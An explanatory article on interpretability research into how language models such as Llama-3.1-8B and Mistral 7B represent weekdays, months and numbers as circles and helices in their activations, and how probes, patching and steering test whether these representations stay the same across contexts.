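# Do language models use the same circles and helices for days, months and numbers in every context?

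## Circles and helices in a model's activations, and what counts as the same one

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and changes those lists step by step until they yield a prediction. Some sets of related concepts form simple shapes in these lists. The days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, and so do the months. Whole numbers lie along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

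The word "Monday" appears in many settings, such as a timetable, a question about which day comes five days later, or a prompt that declares a new order of the week. Whether a model uses the same circle in all of them depends partly on the model and partly on what "the same circle" means. The phrase can mean several things, and two prompts can pass one test of sameness and fail another.

### Activations, layers and positions

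Llama-3.1-8B, the model from Meta behind much of the evidence, is open-weight, which means that anyone can download its parameters. It has 32 layers. At each token it holds a vector of 4,096 numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the update at one token as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the output of layer l's attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) is the output of its MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time. The running vector h is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and token position is an activation.

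Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." In Llama-3.1-8B, "Monday" is a single token, with one activation at layer 2 and another at layer 28. The comma and the full stop have their own activations. Attention carries information only from left to right, so the activation at "Monday" can reflect "On" but nothing about the train, while the activation at the full stop can reflect the whole sentence. The readout position is the token at which an experimenter takes the activation.

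Activations with 4,096 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so most studies start with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. For weekdays, an experimenter might run many sentences through the model, average the activations for each day into a centroid, subtract the mean of the seven centroids from each, and plot the results along the top two components, where a circle would appear as a ring of seven points.

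PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them in the prompts used. Gupta and colleagues saw this with prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The first component almost entirely tracked the clock time, and the weekday ring appeared in the second and third, so a plot of the top two components would not have shown it.

### The weekday circle and the number helix

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6. The weekday circle puts day k at the point

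(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

The days of the week can be placed on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and each following day a seventh of a turn further on. Tuesday is then at about 51 degrees, or (0.62, 0.78). One step from Sunday leads back to Monday, so moving on by n days always means turning by n sevenths of a full turn, even across the end of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported such circles in several language models, using exactly this formula as the target when they looked for them.

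Real circles are less evenly spaced. In one plane of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. They also argue that the word "ring" suggests too much, since activations from natural text form seven clusters with almost nothing between them. Here, "circle" refers only to the arrangement of the seven points, not to anything that lies between them.

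Numbers need more than a circle, because a single circle would sooner or later put two different numbers on the same point. Kantamneni and Tegmark model the activation for a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₘ), sin(2πa/Tₘ)]ᵀ

The term a is linear and represents the number's size. Each cosine and sine pair is a Fourier feature, a circle that the numbers go round once every T steps. The matrix C, fitted by linear regression, gives each of the 2m + 1 terms its own direction in the model's activation space. With one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix. If there are more, it describes several circles that share one axis, which are still called a helix for convenience.

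Kantamneni and Tegmark chose periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 for the circles in their number helix. The numbers 7 and 17 fall on the same point of the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 because they share a last digit. They are 36 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, and the linear term separates them by ten units. The same formula describes the weekday circle if it has a single period of 7 and no linear term.

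Circles and helices can arise from regularities in text, even when no calculation requires them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted how often words occur near one another in Wikipedia and found that the count for two months depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them. In a table of these counts, each row is the previous row shifted by one place, so the principal components are sines and cosines. The slowest sine and cosine complete one cycle per year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Karkada and colleagues proved this for word embeddings, simple models that learn only from co-occurrence counts, and found a matching circle in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The circle in the word embeddings survived when they removed every co-occurrence of one month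 with another, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also indicate the season. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a circle of months by applying PCA directly to word occurrences in a Wikipedia corpus, without a network, and a small autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it) learned the same circle. They contrast this with networks that learn modular addition, where the training data contain no such correlations and the circle arises because the computation needs sines and cosines. Removing the sine and cosine directions from such a network cut its accuracy from 100% to about 3%. A circle of months in a language model might arise in either way, and we cannot determine which from a plot alone.

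### Probes, patches and learned subspaces

A probe is a simple function, usually linear, fitted to recover some quantity from activations. For weekdays, Engels and colleagues reduced each activation to its top five principal components, then used least squares to fit a linear map from those five numbers to the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), where k is the number of the day in the prompt. Applied to a new activation, the map returns a point whose angle gives the day.

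Reducing the activations to five components guards against overfitting. With 4,096 dimensions and only seven days, an unrestricted linear map could arrange the seven centroids in almost any order. Even a good probe shows only that the day can be recovered from the activation, not that the model uses it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. For example, a researcher runs the model on "Two days from Friday is" and saves the activation at "Friday" in some layer. The researcher then runs the model on "Two days from Monday is", replaces the activation at "Monday" in the same layer with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, the activation at that layer and position carried the day that the model used to compute its answer.

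An experimenter can also patch a subspace, a small set of directions, and leave the rest of the activation alone. If h₀ is the activation in the original run, h₁ the one from the other run, and R a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the patched activation is

h = h₀ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₀)

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the subspace to patch by training. The experimenter first writes down a causal account of the task, for instance that the model combines a starting day with an offset to get an answer day. The original prompt might be "What day is three days after Friday?" (Monday), and the second prompt "What day is one day after Tuesday?" (Wednesday). Patching only the starting day from the second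 prompt into the first should change the answer to Friday, which is three days after Tuesday. Patching only the offset should give Saturday, which is one day after Friday, and patching the answer should give Wednesday. DAS keeps the model frozen and adjusts R by gradient descent to make the outputs match the chosen prediction as often as possible. The share of prompt pairs on which they match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

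Geiger and colleagues show why the search has to cover directions instead of individual coordinates. They built a tiny network that computes "p and q" with two hidden units, each of which mixes the two inputs through a 20-degree rotation. Patching one unit at a time gave wrong predictions, but patching after undoing the rotation gave the right answer every time. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes distributed alignment search (DAS) as activation patching in a transformed basis, with one leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

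### Four claims that share a name

The claim that a model uses the same weekday representation in a story and in a calendar question means, at its weakest, that both prompts produce the same shape, a ring of days in calendar order. The usual evidence is a PCA plot for each kind of prompt. *Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) uses a numerical version, representational similarity analysis (RSA), which computes the distance between every pair of day centroids and checks how well the ranking of those distances agrees with the number of steps between the two days around the week.

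A stronger claim is that the two rings lie in the same subspace. This can be tested by measuring the principal angles between their planes. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other, and the second is the smallest angle among the directions that remain. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, average the cosines of these angles. An average of 0 means that the subspaces are perpendicular, and 1 means that they coincide or that the larger contains the smaller. They also compare the result with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. Random subspaces of a few dimensions barely overlap in a space of thousands, so an average can be far above chance even when most of each subspace lies outside the other.

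Two rings can lie in the same plane but place the days at different positions within it. Testing whether each day has the same position requires fitting a probe on one kind of prompt, applying it unchanged to the other, and checking whether it still identifies each day correctly.

The most important claim for explaining an answer is that the circle has the same causal role in both prompts, meaning that later layers use a day's position on it in the same way to produce the output. To test this by patching, the experimenter copies the contents of the subspace from a run on one prompt into a run on the other and checks whether the answer changes to the one the causal account predicts.

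### Four prompts in four dimensions

A toy example shows that some of these claims can hold when others fail. Let the activation space have four dimensions, and write θ for 2πk/7, the angle of day k. On prompt A, the circle lies in dimensions 1 and 2. On prompt B, an identical circle lies in dimensions 3 and 4. On prompt C, A's circle is shifted by the constant vector (2, 0, 0, 0), and on prompt D, it is rotated by one day. The probe, fitted on A, returns the first two coordinates.

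| Prompt | Activation for day k | Cosines of principal angles with A's plane | Output of A's probe for Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (cos θ, sin θ, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 | (1, 0), Monday |
| B | (0, 0, cos θ, sin θ) | 0 and 0 | (0, 0), no day at all |
| C | (2 + cos θ, sin θ, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 | (3, 0), far outside the circle |
| D | (cos(θ + 2π/7), sin(θ + 2π/7), 0, 0) | 1 and 1 | (0.62, 0.78), Tuesday |

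Separate PCA plots of the four prompts look alike. PCA finds whichever plane the points occupy, so the plots don't show B's change of dimensions. It also subtracts the mean, which removes C's shift. Seven evenly spaced points vary equally in every direction within their plane, so the orientation of each plot is arbitrary and doesn't reveal D's turn. RSA gives all four prompts the same score if the experimenter subtracts the mean first, because the distances between days are the same in each prompt.

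The principal angles distinguish only B, while the probe's errors reveal all the differences. On B, the probe returns the origin for every day. On C, the angle for Monday is still right, but the shift has moved the whole circle to one side. The nearest match is therefore Monday for five of the seven days, while Wednesday is read as Tuesday and Saturday as Sunday. Subtracting C's own mean corrects these errors. Subtracting D's mean changes nothing because it is already zero, and the probe still reads every day as one day late.

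The effect of a patch depends on the layers that follow it. Suppose those layers decode each prompt using its own layout. Writing the first two coordinates of A's Monday into a run on D then gives the answer for Sunday, because (1, 0) is Sunday's position in D. The patch is off by one day, in the opposite direction from the probe. Writing the same two numbers into a run on B leaves the answer unchanged, because B's later layers read the day from dimensions 3 and 4. The patch would also fail on a prompt that matched A in every coordinate, and so passed every geometric test, if that prompt's answer came from some other token.

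Shifts like C's are common in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues took 32,799 short web excerpts that end in a weekday and made seven versions of each, one per day, with the preceding words unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B at layer 28, activations for the same day were scattered over about 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Subtracting the mean of each excerpt's seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23, which shows that the preceding words had mostly moved all seven days together, with little rotation.

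Feucht and colleagues found something closer to D when they patched the results of weekday questions into plain sums. They had counted Monday as 1, but the model's outputs were four too high, as if Monday were 5. They have no firm explanation. A researcher who scored only exact matches would have concluded that nothing transferred.

### Stating the layer and the position

All of these comparisons make the large assumption that both activations come from comparable places in the network. For questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", Gupta and colleagues could recover the day perfectly at the weekday token in Llama-3.1-8B from layer 2 onwards. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, recovery was no better than chance at layer 2 and did not pass 80% until layer 18. In the web excerpts, the ring at positions after the weekday shrank to about a tenth of its radius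 at the weekday itself. Two studies of the same model and sentences could therefore both be correct even if one reported a clear circle and the other almost none.

Causal results also vary with the layer. On the same calendar questions, when Gupta and colleagues moved the activation at the weekday token from one day's centroid to another's, the answer changed to match about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Yet Feucht and colleagues, also working on Llama-3.1-8B, could fit the circle at that token across the layers. The most likely reason is that attention has already copied the day to the last token by then, so changing the activation at the weekday token no longer affects the answer. A failed intervention at layer 22 is therefore not evidence against a successful one at layer 10.

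A probe can fail to transfer even between nearby layers, and the cause can be a poor probe as easily as a different representation. Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, and used it to overwrite the day in calendar prompts. At layer 8 this moved the model's preference strongly towards the new answer, with an average score of −2.58, where more negative means a larger effect. At layer 6 the same probe had practically no effect (0.03). However, a second probe, also fitted at layer 8 but in a plane obtained by another method, scored −2.32 at layer 6. The two layers therefore shared a usable plane, which the first probe had failed to capture.

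The position at which activations are measured matters most when a prompt gives the days a new order. David and Fomin gave Gemma-31B, a larger Google model, a rule that scrambled the order of the weekdays, and measured the layout at several positions in the same prompts. At the weekday token the centroids still followed the calendar, but by the end of the sentence they followed the scrambled order. Whether a prompt appears to override the calendar therefore depends on which position is measured.

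## Comparing activations across ordinary text and different questions

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle without asking a model anything about weekdays. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few of them at a time. For an activation x, it minimises

‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ‖ReLU(Ex)‖₀

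The matrix E turns the activation into a list of scores, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and each score sets how much of its direction goes into the rebuilt activation. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second term counts the nonzero scores, and λ sets how much each one adds to the total. Researchers call the directions features because many of them are active only on text about one recognisable thing.

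A circle takes up two dimensions, so a single feature can't represent one. Two perpendicular features could, but almost every point on the circle would then need both, and the autoencoder's sparsity penalty is larger for two active features than for one. Engels and colleagues argued that the autoencoder would instead learn many features pointing at different parts of the circle. Neighbouring features would point in similar directions, so grouping features by direction should put them together. In the simplest version, the researchers linked every pair of features whose cosine similarity passed a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the results with PCA.

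A two-dimensional cluster may be a combination of simpler features. Latitude and longitude, for example, might vary independently, so two one-dimensional features would describe them just as well. Dog breeds might be separate features, only one of which is active at a time. Engels and colleagues scored clusters for the first possibility by finding the rotation at which the two coordinates shared the least information, and for the second by finding the thin band that contained the most points. A ring fits neither description, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values and no thin band covers most of the ring.

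In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the search found circles for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 clusters on the combined score, though the researchers had first picked them out by eye. In Mistral 7B, the researchers found circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components because the first tracked how strongly the features were active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

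GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but it does calendar arithmetic about as well as random guessing. It answered 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" correctly, where guessing would average 7, and 10 of 144 similar month problems, where guessing would average 12. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day problems and 125 of the month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. A circle in calendar order therefore doesn't show that a model can do calendar arithmetic. This is expected if the circle comes from the statistics of text, as Karkada and colleagues propose.

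In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues projected the activations from their weekday questions onto the plane that clustering had found at layer 8, and the days again formed a circle. This is the same plane that transferred well from layer 8 to layer 6 in the earlier probe comparison. However, they fitted a new probe within the plane for the questions, so the result supports a subspace shared across contexts but doesn't establish that each day keeps the same angle.

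The search may also miss shapes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that an autoencoder can represent a curved shape either with a small group of features that spans the whole subspace or with many features that each cover one patch. In practice they found a mixture of the two, with some parts of a shape split very finely and others covered several times over. Features for distant patches may point in quite different directions, so grouping features by similarity alone may not put them together. Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by whether they tend to fire together or to exclude one another, which recovered known shapes and some new ones. The short list of circles from the earlier search is therefore weak evidence about how many others exist.

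### Weekdays in web text

To test how steady the weekday circle is across ordinary text, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The excerpts were each 16 tokens long and included news reports, opening hours and a daily devotional. The researchers rewrote each one with all seven days and ran the versions through Llama-3.1-8B. They set aside about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane.

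The rewriting made it possible to tell whether neighbouring days overlapped because the preceding words moved a day along the circle or because they shifted the whole circle sideways. Most of the overlap came from the sideways shift. Removing that shift, without applying any rotation, left a scatter of 0.23 of the circle's radius. The circle's size also varied with the text.

Even if all of the leftover 0.23 ran along the circle, it would amount to a typical error of about 13 degrees, which is small compared with the average of 51 degrees between neighbouring days. For ordinary text, this supports the first three of the four senses of "the same circle" set out earlier: the days have the same layout, in the same plane, at nearly the same angles once the shared shift is removed. The experiment doesn't test the fourth sense because it doesn't change any activations.

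The weekday plane covers two of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so a text could move Monday and Friday differently in the remaining dimensions without changing the plot. The scatter measurements also come from a single late layer. They rule out only the narrow possibility that ordinary context regularly moves a day towards its neighbour within the plane.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

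Engels and colleagues had seen signs that a day's position on the circle can shift with the surrounding words. They ran phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" through Mistral 7B and projected the layer-30 activations onto the weekday plane. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the late version closer to the next. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously, in which case the seven day names would be points along it.

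Gupta and colleagues tested whether the angle represents time in Llama-3.1-8B, using the sentences mentioned earlier that give a clock time and a day. If it does, the hours of a single day should spread over about a seventh of the circle, or 26 degrees either side of the day's midpoint. The largest shift they measured was 6.3 degrees. Early hours did shift towards the previous day, confirming the original observation, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", moved the days by similar amounts.

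The model does represent the hour, but about 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the weekday plane. To test which part the model uses, Gupta and colleagues took sentences that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and changed the activation at the weekday. Moving it halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the part of the early–late difference that points off the circle made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

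That is strong evidence against the clock interpretation for Llama-3.1-8B. It is a little weaker for Mistral 7B, where Engels and colleagues made their observation, because the steering test of the hour was run on a different model. But the original evidence was only a small displacement in a plot, and the weather phrases show that such a displacement can easily arise.

The space between two days might also represent doubt about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences that divide confidence between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the pair of days, their order and the rest of the wording, and read the layer-28 activation at the final full stop.

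As the sentences became less certain, the activations moved inwards, towards the centre of the circle, along the line belonging to one of the two days. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius, while the angle to the nearest day hardly changed. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lined up with that day instead and moved out again. The same pattern held when the sentences used percentages or odds. (For adjacent days, the two groups lay too close together to separate cleanly.)

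Averaging the activations would have hidden the two groups. If half the activations lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, their mean falls between the two and could be mistaken for Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by measuring the groups separately. Steering at an early layer also gives evidence against in-between days, since moving an activation evenly around the circle changes the output in seven steps. When comparing contexts, an activation at an in-between angle is therefore better treated as a sign of a shifted circle or mixed groups than as an in-between day.

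### Testing a shape against its rivals

The comparisons so far have varied the text around a day. Studying what happens when only the question at the end of a prompt changes requires a way to compare other shapes with the circle. A PCA plot doesn't show how much better a circle fits than a semicircle. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, propose a method in which the experimenter first chooses a shape and then measures how well it fits.

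The choice takes the form of a distance between labels. Put the days of the year on a scale from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December, and let δ be the difference between two dates on that scale. For a straight line, the distance is δ, which puts the two ends of the year as far apart as possible. For a circle it is

d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

This is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1, so New Year's Eve and New Year's Day land together. For clusters, the distance is 0 between two items with the same label and 1 between any others. The method then looks for a linear map W from activations x to a few dimensions, three in most of the experiments, that reproduces the chosen distances. The loss, summed over all pairs of prompts, is

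L = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

where yᵢ is the label of prompt i. Minimising this directly is slow, so Tiblias and colleagues take a shortcut. They first lay out the labels as points with the right distances between them, then fit a regularised linear regression from the activations to those points. With the circular distance, this amounts to nearly the same thing as the circular probe that Engels and colleagues used. What the method adds is that any other shape can take the circle's place.

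To score a fit, they apply W to activations that it has not seen and compute the stress:

S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

A stress S of zero would mean that every distance was exactly right. The reported score is −log S, so higher is better. Shuffling the labels as a check lowered the circle's score on a question about dates to about 1.0 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Llama model tuned to follow instructions. That is roughly half the usual value, so the method does not simply impose a circle on any data it receives.

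### The same dates under two questions

Each prompt describes three people doing the same thing, usually an everyday activity, on different dates, as in "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January." One set of prompts ends with a cue about order, such as "The first person that took a bus was". Another set opens the same way but asks about a season, as in "The only person that moved the lawn in fall is". Each prompt's label comes from the person who is the correct answer, and is a day of the year in the first set and one of four seasons in the second.

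Tiblias and colleagues found that, at the last token of the prompt, a circle fitted best for the question about order and clusters for the question about seasons. They describe this as the model reshaping one layout into another to suit the question. The ranking was the same in all the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in their resampling analysis. The scores below are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and include five of the seven shapes they tried.

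| Shape | Who was first? | Who did it in a given season? |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2.27 | 6.52 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 6.55 |
| Straight line | 1.85 | 6.31 |
| Logarithmic line | 1.23 | 6.23 |
| Clusters | 0.46 | 6.85 |

The first column supports some kind of curve over a line, but its support for a closed circle is weaker, because a semicircle, which leaves December far from January, scores only 0.12 lower. Clusters score poorly, as expected, because only four points can be equally far from one another in three dimensions, so hundreds of different dates could not fit that pattern.

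Every shape scores well in the second column. When activations form four tight groups in a space of thousands of dimensions, a linear map can put those groups almost anywhere, whether in a line, around a curve or at the corners of a pyramid. The high scores therefore show that the season is very easy to read at the last token, but they are much weaker evidence of how the model arranges the four seasons relative to one another.

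A third question, about who did something in a warm or a cold month, is the extreme case. It has only two labels, which leaves one distance to reproduce, and six of the seven shapes got the same score, 6.31. Tiblias and colleagues advise using simpler probes in such cases.

They also report that, in repeated cross-validation, the best shape usually did no better statistically than the second or third, and sometimes the fourth. They separated these near-ties by resampling the data 500 times, but more resampling can make a small difference reliable without making it larger. They suggest that the search for a single best shape may be mistaken, and that a model might hold several usable layouts at once. Karkada and colleagues' theory gives some reason to expect this. It predicts that calendar words also vary along further pairs of directions, tracing progressively smaller circles that go round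 two, three or more times a year. A linear map can combine these circles in different proportions to produce different shapes from the same activations.

The method can separate shapes when the data do. For how often an event recurs, from daily to every few years, a logarithmic line scored 3.57 in the same model and an evenly spaced line 1.81. (The intervals in the prompts were themselves spaced roughly logarithmically, so even this result may partly reflect the choice of examples.)

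The comparison between circle and clusters has a more serious problem. A prompt that asks who did something in fall has the word "fall" just before its last token, and the season in the prompt is always the correct person's season. The model could therefore form four groups at the last token by carrying that word forward, without converting any date into a season. This would also explain why the season scores are so much higher than the date scores. The experimenters also fitted season labels to the season prompts, so they weren't looking for a circle of dates there, and one could still be present. The safest reading is that different information is readily available at the last token under the two questions. The results don't settle whether the model has turned a circle into clusters.

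### The date token and the last token

Tiblias and colleagues also tracked the fit at the date itself. In the early layers, the activations at the date's last token were well organised, while those at later tokens were not. Over the following layers, the structure at the date faded and a similar one formed at the end of the prompt and at the answer. These later copies had noticeably higher stress, meaning a worse fit, probably because a token near the end of a prompt also carries information about many other things.

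The transfer is not always detectable. In prompts about the time of day, the activations formed a circle at the time expression, but the method found no good structure at the last token, so an experimenter who read only that token would have missed the circle. These prompts also state the current hour before asking who acted most recently. The representations of the two times might interfere with each other, or the last token might not hold the relevant time at all.

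To test whether the answers depended on the organised directions, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to those directions at the date token in the first layer. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, even when they disturbed only two dimensions. The same noise in randomly chosen subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This links the subspace to the task, but noise destroys everything in a subspace at once, so the experiment can't show that later layers use the circular arrangement rather than, say, a plain record of the month.

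As with GPT-2, a clear shape did not guarantee accurate answers. Only the instruction-tuned Llama models beat chance on these tasks, but the Qwen and Gemma models also produced clear shapes. The analysis included only prompts that a model had answered correctly, but a model guessing among three names would still get about a third right.

### Context as a movement of concepts

A broader study treats the effect of context as something to measure in its own right. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, took about 1,000 English words and put each into six short prompts. One was neutral: "Thinking of the following concept: w." The others drew attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. In each case they read the activation at the word itself. For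 a word w and a prompt τ, the displacement is

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

where r is the activation and τ₀ the neutral prompt. If context only ever shifted a whole vocabulary together, every word would have the same displacement.

Across models and depths, the leading principal component of the displacements accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variance, so no single direction explained most of the variation. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less. Concrete words, such as names of objects, deviated less from the average direction than abstract ones. These correlations were modest, around 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value, but appeared in models from several families.

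This finding is compatible with the web-text result, where all seven days moved together. Hu and colleagues report an average squared angle between the displacements and their mean direction that corresponds to roughly 38 to 50 degrees, whereas unrelated directions in a space this large would give an angle close to 90 degrees. The displacements therefore included a substantial shared shift as well as individual movement. Gupta and colleagues also looked only at the plane where the circle lies, and weekdays are less likely than most words to move separately because they appear in almost interchangeable sentences.

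Hu and colleagues interpret their results to mean that context moves each concept while the relations between concepts stay stable. The claim that context moves concepts is well supported. The evidence for stable relations is less direct than it sounds, because the agreement they measured is mostly between models. Two models given the same prompt arranged the words in similar ways, and the pattern of displacements in one model helped to predict held-out displacements in another. This doesn't establish that one model keeps the same arrangement when the prompt changes.

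The same researchers, Hu, Niu and Varma, tested that more directly with numbers in *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026). They read activations at the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order and other topics. They averaged the activations for each number within a task, then shifted, rotated and rescaled one task's layout to match another's as closely as possible. The layouts had nearly the same shape, with an average remaining mismatch of about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers.

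However, they mostly occupied different directions, like prompts A and B in the earlier toy example. In Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen with extra training on mathematics, the main components of one task usually captured less than 20% of the variance in another. Differences in wording probably explain some of this separation, because the overlap measure used individual activations, which vary with the wording as well as the number. The weekday study removed this variation by changing only the day in a fixed text, and it found one common plane.

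### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The studies that found a stable layout read the activation at the concept's own token (the weekday at the end of a web excerpt, or the number in a sentence), while those that found the layout changing with the task read it at the end of the prompt. At "Monday", a model has to represent which day the text has just named, but at the last token of a question it has to compute an answer, which may be another day, a season or somebody's name.

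In the date experiments, the dates come before the question, and attention can't use later text. The activation at "January" is therefore exactly the same whether the question is about who was first or who acted in winter, so that comparison can't test stability. The web excerpts can, because the text that varies comes before the weekday and could have rearranged the days. It mostly shifted all the days together instead.

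Whether the day can be read from later tokens depends on the text. In the web excerpts, Gupta and colleagues could rarely identify the day above chance after the weekday token, even when they fitted a new plane at each later position. In their sentences about uncertain schedules, the final full stop still showed which day the sentence favoured. In calendar questions, the day became readable at the last token by the later layers. Plausibly, the model carries the day forward when it helps to predict what comes next, and it helped little in much of the web text. The change also appeared late in the prompt in David and Fomin's scrambled weeks.

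A fairer test of whether a question changes how the model represents dates would put the question first. For example, a prompt could ask who took a bus in spring and then list the people and their dates. The activation at each date could then depend on the question, and a probe fitted on prompts without a question would show whether it did.

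## Changing the circle during calendar questions

The comparisons so far show how weekdays, months and dates are arranged in a model's activations. To test whether the model uses that arrangement, an experimenter has to change it while the model is answering and see whether the answer changes to match.

Engels and colleagues changed the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". The 49 weekday prompts cover durations of one to seven days, and the 144 month prompts cover one to twelve months. Both models did very poorly on equivalent sums without the calendar wording, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡".

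### Writing a new day into the circle

Suppose the experimenter wants the model to answer "Two days from Monday is" as if the prompt said Thursday. Engels and colleagues began with their circular probe at the weekday token, which places Monday near (1, 0). Thursday's point, (−0.90, 0.43), comes from the formula for the circle, so the experiment uses no activation from a prompt about Thursday.

They then built a new activation from x̄, the average activation at the weekday token over all the prompts. Written out in full, it is

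x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c′ − PWx̄)

W holds the probe's five principal directions, P is its map from five numbers to two, and c′ is Thursday's point. PWx̄ is the average activation's position in the probe's plane. The pseudoinverse P⁺ and the transpose Wᵀ convert a movement in that plane into one in the full activation space. The probe maps the new activation exactly to Thursday's point, and everything outside the plane is the same for every prompt.

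The averaging removes information about the day that other parts of the activation may also carry. If those parts still encoded Monday, later layers could use them as a backup and counteract the change.

The last step is to run the remaining layers and compare two answers. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Engels and colleagues subtracted the logit of the new answer, Saturday, from that of the original answer, Wednesday. A negative result means that Saturday is now more probable than Wednesday. Each unit of difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7, so a result of −2.58 makes Saturday about 13 times as probable as Wednesday. This comparison leaves out the other five days, so it doesn't show how often the new answer was the model's most probable one.

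Engels and colleagues tried all six other days on every weekday prompt and all eleven other months on every month prompt, 1,878 changes in all. In early layers, writing the new point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation at the day or month token with one from a prompt about the new day or month. Writing the point usually worked better than replacing the five principal components and leaving the rest alone, presumably because the rest still carried the old day or month. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the last token.

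Two numbers are therefore enough to determine which day the rest of the network counts from. The experiment doesn't show that the model needs them, because the averaging removed anything else that might have determined the day.

### Steering with a plane from ordinary text

The probe in that experiment came from the calendar questions themselves, so the result doesn't show whether other kinds of text use the same plane. Engels and colleagues ran a more informative test of this by repeating the weekday intervention with the second of the two probes compared earlier. This circular probe was fitted inside the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found in general text at layer 8 of Mistral 7B.

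| Probe, fitted at layer 8 | Average logit difference at layer 8 | Average logit difference at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| In the top five components of the calendar prompts | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| In the plane from general text | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the text-derived plane does somewhat worse, giving odds of about 7 to 1 for the new answer instead of 13 to 1. At layer 6, it still gives about 10 to 1, while the probe fitted to the task leaves the two answers equally likely.

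We would expect that near-zero score if the averaging had removed Monday and the probe had failed to supply Thursday. The model would then have no day to count from, and its remaining biases would cancel out over all the pairs of days. If the model had still given its original answer, the score would have been positive whenever that answer was right.

The difference probably arises because the task probe was trained on only 49 prompts, so it could rely on any direction that happened to track the day at layer 8. A plane derived from many different texts is less likely to reflect such coincidences.

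This is good evidence that calendar questions use a plane that is also present in ordinary text. It doesn't show whether each day keeps the same angle in both. A stricter test would take both the plane and the angles from text and use them unchanged to steer answers to calendar questions.

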